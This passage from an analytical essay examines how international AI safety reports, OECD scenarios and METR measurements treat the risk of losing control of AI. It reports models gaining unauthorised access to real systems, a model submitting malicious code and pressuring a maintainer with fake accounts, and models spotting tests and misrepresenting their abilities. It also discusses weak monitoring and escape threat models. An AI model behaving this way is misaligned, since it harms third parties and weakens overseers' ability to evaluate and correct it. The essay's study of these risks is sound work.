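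Some researchers supported the concern with mathematical models. In these models, most of the goals that a capable system might acquire from training would lead it to seek power or undermine control, because an overseer could interfere with almost any goal. Bengio's main criticism was that some of the key models treat every goal as equally likely. Suppose that 100 goals fit the training data and that 90 of them give a system a reason to avoid oversight (both numbers are invented). If all the goals are equally likely, the chance of a dangerous one is 90%. If training strongly favours the other ten, the chance could be 5%, so the mathematics alone doesn't show how often training produces dangerous goals.

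Even a loss of control might not be catastrophic. Bengio pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that researchers had described only in broad outline how a loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

Events in 2026 provided some evidence about how models behave outside artificial experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the models would defy people. They are better evidence about oversight, because Anthropic did not identify one January incident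 until August, after an earlier search had missed it.

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 provides stronger evidence. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in October that when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often. This falls far short of a loss of control, and AISI found that no harm resulted. But it shows a capable model acting against people's interests in pursuit of a task. In 2025, researchers had mostly studied such behaviour in contrived settings.

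### Three expert opinions and no percentages

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible and some considered it likely. Others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe. The chapter on loss of control contains no survey probabilities or counts of how many experts held each opinion.

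An expert who expects people to lose control of AI in 30 years could still call it implausible within the next several years, and some experts did think such risks were decades away. "Modest" could also describe both a 1% and a 15% likelihood. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from experts considering different time frames or using words differently, but without numbers nobody can tell how much.

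To show that the concern was serious, Bengio cited a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several hundred researchers and developers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the concern was not confined to a few outsiders. But readers can't tell from the signatures how common it was, because the list leaves out people who declined to sign.

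Bengio suggested that the disagreement came partly from the evidence being hard to interpret and extrapolate from. He asked for better measurements of capabilities, clearer accounts of what a system would need to escape control, and more observations of misalignment. He thought evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, because companies have a financial interest in the results of tests on their own models.

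### How "current systems cannot do this" ages

The statement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities was about the AI of December 2024, when the experts finished writing the report. A reader in 2026 may take "current" to mean the AI of that year, but the 2025 report provides no evidence about 2026 systems.

The growth in models' time horizon, the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, suggests how quickly such statements go out of date. In October 2025, Bengio reported that leading models' time horizon on software tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it reached up to 27 hours in METR's latest tests, which used newer and harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold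 a year.

Suppose that a model needs a time horizon of 200 hours to take some dangerous step (the figure is invented). A model with a horizon of two hours falls short by a factor of 100, but at the recent rate of growth, new models would close that gap in about two years. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach 200 hours in about ten months. This assumes that the trend continues and that software tasks are a fair guide to the dangerous step. A system trying to escape control would also probably need to succeed much more than half the time.

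Several of the ten capabilities have advanced well beyond the basic versions seen in o1. By late 2026, AI had out-argued champion debaters, broken into hardened networks and copied itself from start to finish in simplified tests. It also speeds up AI development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. P(capable) is harder to treat as zero than it was in January 2025, so the overall risk depends more on P(use, given capable), where the evidence is much weaker.

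### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

By 2026, companies were judging in their own risk assessments whether models were still too weak to be dangerous, a question that international reports had previously addressed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), written as practice for such assessments, examined the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It rated the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

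Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* made a longer argument about newer models. Anthropic claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. It concluded that the risk as of July was low. An argument with several independent supports can hold even if one of them fails, so it matters which of these claims the evidence supports.

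In October, METR's evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic had aligned them well or had good safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and had little confidence that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

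Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A more capable successor trained in the same way might also be safe if the current model is safe because it is well aligned, but may not be if the current model is safe because it is weak. Anthropic listed among the limitations of its own assessment that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale".

Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

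METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So for at least one of the ten capabilities, independent evaluators could no longer say with confidence that the best models were below their developer's warning threshold.

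### Are these judgements speculation?

Critics can object that all such judgements are speculation about systems that do not exist. If AI never gains the capabilities a judgement depends on, nobody can prove that judgement wrong. The 2025 chapter relies partly on simple game-playing systems, simplified mathematics and an analogy with a dog. Its central idea, that of an AI system's "goals", is also unclear, since Bengio admitted that researchers do not understand it well and cannot observe goals directly in general-purpose models.

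Defenders can reply that evaluators can measure the necessary capabilities one by one in existing systems, for example by testing whether a model can hack a network, persuade a stranger or copy itself. If a model fails, evaluators can repeat the test on its successors to see how quickly they improve. Researchers had named the ten capabilities before most of these results came in, so the results could have weakened the case for concern. That case would now be much weaker if models had stayed at the level of o1.

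This is a good reply about capabilities, although passing ten separate tests doesn't show that a system could combine the abilities against people who are trying to stop it. The reply is much weaker on whether a model would use those abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss of control nascent and wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra raises these doubts even though she thinks the risk is serious. The critics are largely right that the evidence about behaviour is poor, but that is no reason to assume that models will behave well.

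The measurements may also become less reliable as models improve. In October 2025, Bengio described a few laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and gave misleading answers about their abilities or training. METR (2026) argued in March that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence for its alignment in Anthropic's assessment. A model with enough situational awareness to be dangerous might therefore hide the other capabilities that evaluators are looking for.

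A model's capabilities can be hard to measure even if it hides nothing. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement. To make a harder one, evaluators may have to pay skilled people to spend days on each task for comparison. If the tests become too easy for the models, evaluators will lose the main evidence METR relied on when it agreed that the risk was low.

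## The 2026 International AI Safety Report and the OECD scenarios

The 2025 report described three possible paces of AI progress without giving a rate or an end date for any of them. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced these with four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues described what AI could do in each scenario and added rough numbers, so observers can compare the scenarios with later measurements. In the first scenario, AI is about as capable in 2030 as it was in 2025, whereas even the slowest pace in the 2025 report involved some progress.

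### Four futures for 2030

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Compute, data and algorithms after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does short, clearly defined tasks but needs detailed prompts and checking, and still makes things up | Scaling and reasoning training stop adding ability, or developers run short of compute, data or money; no major new algorithm appears |
| Progress slows | Acts as a useful assistant on well-defined tasks of hours or days; remembers key facts but struggles to learn new skills | Scaling still helps, but less than before, so investors fund less of it; new algorithms bring gradual gains |
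| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people about a month, within limits that people set; learns on the job to some extent | Compute and data grow at recent rates until 2030; better versions of current methods, or new ones, overcome many weaknesses |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, and pursues broad goals that it can revise | Scaling continues or speeds up, researchers make breakthroughs, and AI contributes more and more to its own development |

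Hobbs and colleagues write that investment, public attitudes or policy, as well as technical factors, could bring about any of the four scenarios, and that a government might deliberately stall development. The 2025 report did not make clear whether slow progress included a deliberate slowdown.

The OECD also scores AI on nine human abilities, using a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is roughly human level. "Metacognition" in the table means monitoring one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know.

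| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
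| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

These scores are hypothetical and coarse. The first two scenarios have the same score on five of the nine abilities, including memory, although AI remembers noticeably more in the second. Hobbs and colleagues also assumed that the abilities keep improving at their current rates relative to one another. They therefore added eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but cannot retain what it learns, and "Digital-Only AI", which is highly capable on a computer but nearly useless in a robot. Another variant goes beyond the fourth scenario to superintelligence.

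### Whether the inputs can keep growing

The third scenario requires training compute to keep growing at its recent rate, which Bengio and colleagues put at about fivefold a year for the largest models. Their chapter on future capabilities says in its summary that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits, but in its main text that the trend would lead to roughly 3,000 times as much. Three years of fivefold growth gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the figures probably count from different starting dates. A reader who sees only one of them could misjudge how much compute growth the scenario assumes by a factor of about 25.

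Reasoning training faces an earlier limit. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold a year and would catch up in 2026 with the total available for training. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Some of the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have come from a one-time increase in compute for reasoning training.

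OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how progress could slow even while scaling works. It was the company's largest model and did better than its predecessors on many tests. But it cost $150 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $10 for GPT-4o, and users did not prefer it. OpenAI later discontinued it. If larger models are better but customers will not pay more for them, investors may stop funding larger models well before chips or electricity run out.

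### Plausible, but without weights

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios" and did not assign probabilities to them. This standard is easy to meet, much like the one the UK government used in 2023 when it said it could not rule out an existential threat.

The OECD paper draws on interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, and a larger OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. The interviewees' predictions of what AI would be able to do in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, but all the experts thought a wide range was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades. It would be reasonable to give the middle scenarios more weight on this evidence, but the paper doesn't report how many experts favoured each one or how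 strongly.

The interviews also provide little independent support for the international report. Bengio was one of the nine interviewees, and six others were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. An eighth works at the AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat.

Like the UK's scenarios, the OECD's do not cover every possibility, and one can follow another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus.

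Bengio and colleagues also gave the scenarios no weights, and found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. But they published a probability for something close to the fourth scenario. Forecasters in a pilot study estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would soon triple, so that AI made as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, if AI did better than human researchers on month-long research projects. This is the kind of conditional probability that the scenarios lack, although a tripled pace would not necessarily produce human-level AI by 2030.

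### The seven-month trend

The report's main measure of progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

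Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The constant β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 80%.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long the agent works, which is usually several times less than the time a human would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of about two hours also doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

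Bengio and colleagues used the 80% horizon on METR's original set of 170 software and research tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon had doubled roughly every seven months for six years, reaching about 30 minutes by 2025. They projected that if this pace held, AI would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. About eight doublings fit between late 2025 and mid-2030, which would turn 30 minutes into 128 hours, or 16 eight-hour working days.

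The projection comes with several warnings. A success rate of 80% is too low for many professional uses. The tasks also leave out common difficulties of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. METR adds that the people it times are new to each project, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

Hobbs and colleagues used the 50% horizon for the main figures in their scenarios, starting from 137 minutes for software. The table gives their rule for each scenario and the result for mid-2030.

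| Scenario | Rule | Software horizon in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The OECD counts a day as 24 hours of human work, so two days means 48 hours, which is more than a normal working week, and 24 days means 576 hours, or over three months of full-time work. An official who reads them as eight-hour working days would underestimate the projections by a factor of three.

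The fourth rule also has an odd mathematical consequence. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, an unlimited number of doublings would take

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Under this rule, the horizon would become infinite in about 2031, so the rule can only roughly describe a few years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if it came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

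### Seven months against 3.6 months

The rate that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026, a doubling about every 3.6 months, is much faster than the seven-month trend. Over four years, or 48 months, the two rates give very different results:

- Doubling every seven months: 2^(48/7) ≈ 116-fold growth
- Doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(48/3.6) ≈ 10,000-fold growth

The best public models had reached 27 hours. From there, the slower rate leads to about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and the faster rate leads to roughly 140 years of such work. Nobody has timed people on tasks that long. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at one month because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that.

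Each figure shows what would happen if one rate held for four years, so neither is a forecast. A forecaster would also have to judge whether money, compute and new training methods would sustain that rate.

Much of the apparent doubling in the speed of progress in 2026 comes from comparing a six-year average with a recent rate. In January, METR (2026) published a revised estimate based on more tasks. It found that horizons had doubled every 196 days (about six and a half months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. On the original tasks, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, or about 3.6 months. Bengio and colleagues could not use the January estimate because they covered only evidence published before December 2025.

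### How far the measurements can be compared

| | Bengio and colleagues | METR, January 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks | 170 | 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more | New, harder tasks with checkable answers |
| Longest horizon | About 30 minutes | 5.3 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Doubling time | 7 months since 2019 | 89 to 196 days, depending on the starting year | 3.6 months |

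Much of the 54-fold gap between 30 minutes and 27 hours comes from the different success rates, rather than from AI progress over about a year. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. The growth rates are easier to compare, because METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The revision made the estimated trend since 2023 about 20% faster, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on this set, so it needed harder tasks to measure the newest models.

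In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal multiples of task length represent equal progress. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated their progress in those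 years. The easier range cannot explain the growth since then, because the models were already past 30 minutes by then.

### Which scenario the measurements fit

For software, the first scenario is no longer credible. Its ceiling was a time horizon of twice the 2025 level, or about 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's original tasks in December 2025, two months before the OECD paper came out. The uncertainty around that estimate was very wide, but a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks leaves little doubt that the ceiling has been passed.

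The other three scenarios are harder to tell apart by their horizons because they diverge slowly at first. The OECD's rules, applied to GPT-5's August 2025 horizon of 137 minutes, give roughly 9 hours for November 2026 if progress slows, 10 if it continues and 12 if it accelerates. The measured 27 hours is above all three, but correcting for an error of the size ErnestScribbler describes could bring it down to 12. Using METR's revised horizon for GPT-5 as the starting point would also raise all three projections by more than half.

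The doubling time is better evidence. By late 2026, it should have been about nine months if progress was slowing, seven if it was continuing and a little under six if it was accelerating. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks much more like the continuing or accelerating scenarios than the slowing one. It is shorter than in the OECD's accelerating scenario, but this doesn't establish that the doubling time is still shrinking, which is how the OECD defines acceleration. The OECD had started all its software projections from a doubling time of seven months, and recent models had already improved faster than that.

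This measure will soon stop distinguishing the top two scenarios. Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach the OECD's one-month limit, the top of the scale, in the spring of 2028 at the faster rate and in the summer of 2029 at the slower one.

The fourth scenario also requires human-level scores on seven abilities, and progress on software is weak evidence of progress on some of them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated the newest designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Physical skills are further behind. In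 the OECD's data, the length of time a car could drive without human intervention doubled only every 20 months.

The late-2026 evidence therefore best fits continued or accelerating progress in software, with slower progress elsewhere. It does not show how AI will advance from 2027 to 2030, and progress could still plateau later.

### AI that helps to build AI

When Hobbs and colleagues wrote their paper, the evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development was mixed. In controlled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI assistants helped programmers complete 26% more tasks in a given time. In another trial, experienced programmers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

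Companies have since reported much larger effects. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's estimate that agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. But OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up by less than this, because research has other bottlenecks. For example, an agent can write code for ten experiments overnight, but the company may have enough chips to run only two.

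In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October the company's agents had completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

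A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that horizons on clean, checkable tasks greatly overstate how much real research AI can do alone. Success on the real tasks still doubled in seven months, so the gap doesn't show that progress has stalled.

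*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The top of the range matches the tripling that forecasters had considered unlikely, but it applies to one company and is measured against a later, faster period.

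A doubled pace does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a cycle in which more capable AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. For the cycle to accelerate by itself, each round must produce a larger gain than the last even if the supply of chips stays fixed. Davidson, who also helped write the 2026 international report, thinks the findings make early automation of AI research much more likely, but he is less sure about runaway acceleration. The doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold research back, but compute could still become the main limit later.

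The condition for the fourth scenario is therefore partly met. AI now contributes substantially to AI research, but nobody has shown that the gains will compound.

### Risks without scenarios

In its executive summary and the introduction to its risks chapter, the 2026 International AI Safety Report does not match any risk to a scenario, and it warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely. Unlike the UK's 2026 scenarios, the OECD's describe what AI can do but not the harm it might cause. Readers must therefore work out for themselves which risks go with which scenario.

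AI-enabled fraud and hacking exist in all four OECD scenarios, but the risk of losing control of AI depends much more on which scenario occurs. If progress slows, people still review AI's important decisions. If progress continues, AI acts with considerable freedom within limits that people set, and if it accelerates, AI can revise its own strategic goals. The scenarios describe how much control people might hand over, but not whether AI would resist attempts to take it back.

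The executive summary's wording on loss of control also changed. The 2025 version reported a "broad consensus" that AI lacked the necessary capabilities. The 2026 version says more directly that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but adds that they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It mentions neither a consensus nor the split between experts who thought loss of control likely and those who thought it implausible.

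Bengio and colleagues weakened the reassurance more with a second addition, writing that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

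## Why the reports give no overall probability of catastrophe

None of the reports estimates the overall chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, though some include probabilities of other events. In 2023 the UK government cited surveys on when human-level AI might arrive, and in 2026 Bengio and colleagues published forecasters' odds that the pace of AI progress would triple. The reports describe the likelihood of catastrophe in other ways, and only some of them explain why.

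| Document | What it gives instead of a probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, Annex A (2023) | Many experts think an existential threat very unlikely, but the evidence cannot rule it out | Limits of forecasting (stated for AI capabilities, inferred for catastrophe) |
| Bengio, interim report (2024) | Experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is | No scientific consensus yet (stated) |
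| Bengio, full report (2025) | Expert opinions from "implausible" to "likely" | Continuing disagreement (inferred) |
| Hobbs and colleagues (2026) | Four scenarios without weights | Too little evidence to discount any of them (stated) |
| Government Office for Science (2026) | Likelihood is outside the scope | Uncertainty differs from risk (stated as a reason for using scenarios) |

### The reasons the authors gave

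In Annex A, the UK government called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Forecasters must make assumptions about the future and may miss important factors, such as what people could achieve by combining several AI systems, or how regulation and public attitudes will affect the technology. They often draw on a narrow pool of expertise, and they have often overestimated or underestimated technological progress. Researchers have also surveyed experts, business leaders and the public about the future of AI since the early 1970s, but the surveys' questions and definitions differ, and some samples were small or unrepresentative.

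These criticisms are about predicting AI's capabilities. They should apply even more to predicting catastrophe, because a forecaster has to predict the capabilities first and then the harm. The government did not make this argument explicitly. It came closest when it wrote that a new danger materialises only if people's strategies for managing a new capability fail, and that this is hard to anticipate precisely.

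The government included some numbers despite the limits of forecasting. Annex A cites surveys that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2068. It also notes that forecasts are more useful when combined with qualitative insight, which is a reason to explain numbers rather than omit them.

The UK government was also more willing to compare likelihoods over a short period. Its companion paper based on intelligence assessments, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, judged that over the next 18 months generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. It rated digital risks, such as hacking, as the most likely. This suggests that Annex A was more cautious because 2030 was further away.

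Bengio gave the most direct explanation in the 2024 interim report, where he wrote that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged". In many cases the experts therefore put forward no confident view and left policymakers to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. The lack of consensus is a good reason not to publish a single agreed number, but Bengio could still have published individual estimates. In the 2025 report he did publish a spread of opinions, but he described them in words, without numbers.

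In its 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science wrote only that estimates of likelihood were out of scope. The reason is probably in the defence of scenarios that follows, where the office distinguished risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. It wrote that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Nobody can calculate the odds for AI in 2030 the way a casino can calculate its chance of losing money on a spin of the roulette wheel. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921.

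The office draws this distinction too sharply. Three years of data led it to drop the scenario in which AI disappoints, so data had resolved part of the uncertainty. The office also made probability judgements in ordinary language, writing that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. If it can judge that, it could probably also make a rough judgement about whether Take-Off is less likely than Slow Burn.

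Politics may also have played a part, although no author said so. Thirty governments nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2025 report, and many readers would have taken a headline probability as a joint official finding despite the disclaimer. The international reports also avoid recommending policies, and a figure such as 10% would have been hard not to read as a demand for drastic action.

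### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Two contributors to the international reports have argued in detail against using such probabilities in policy. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, was a senior adviser to the interim and 2025 reports, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group for the 2025 report. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines three ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic. Their roles don't show that they caused the reports to omit a probability, since the senior advisers also included Stuart Russell, who considers loss of control the default outcome.

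One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases. Forecasters have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither indicates whether people will build superintelligent AI or be able to control it.

A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They then use physics and nuclear test data to estimate the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology develops and how governments respond to it.

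The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, which a sceptic might accept from a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high.

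Suppose that the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasts differ only for the 1% of events whose true probability is below ε. For those events, under a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, F's average advantage is roughly ε. Across all events it is therefore roughly ε², or 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the luck in each score. The number of forecasts needed to be confident that F is better is on the order of

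N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million

Under another common rule, the Brier score, the number is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. A good record in forecasting elections therefore does not show that someone's estimate of a very small risk is accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose a higher number, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions on AI bear the burden of proof. That may be fair in a political debate, but an official who wants the most accurate estimate needs to consider errors in both directions.

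Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is narrower. A government that prohibits the open release of AI models burdens people, and must justify that burden with more than a forecaster's intuition. This is a strong objection to basing a burdensome restriction on one number. It is a much weaker objection to publishing numbers as information, and they do not ask forecasters to stop doing that.

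The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another problem, which is that AI risk has no clear baseline. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids if nobody intervenes, and governments can then decide whether to build a defence. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product, so two people who both put the risk at 5% may be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

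### A forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind up to 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields, including AI. Over several months, participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with cash rewards for success. Because forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored until then, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The table gives the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

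| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight, and a relatively worried expert and a relatively unworried superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, even with money at stake, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. In their written explanations, participants speculated about how AI might behave rather than presenting quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mostly measure how much each group worries about AI.

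Even so, these numbers are more informative than words. A reader who sees only that many experts consider extinction "highly unlikely" cannot tell whether they mean 3% or 0.38%. The percentages also show large disagreement within each group.

Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters if they had to choose, because superforecasters have generally done better than subject experts in past research. But when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. However, the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term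 risk, so this result does not show which group's estimate of extinction risk is more accurate.

An average can also hide how widely estimates differ. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose an official considers ten models of the future equally plausible, and nine give a risk of 0.1% while one gives 15% (the numbers are invented). The average is about 1.6%, but no model gives a figure near that. An official who sees only the average would not know that one disputed model accounts for almost all of the risk.

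### How the UK rates other dangers

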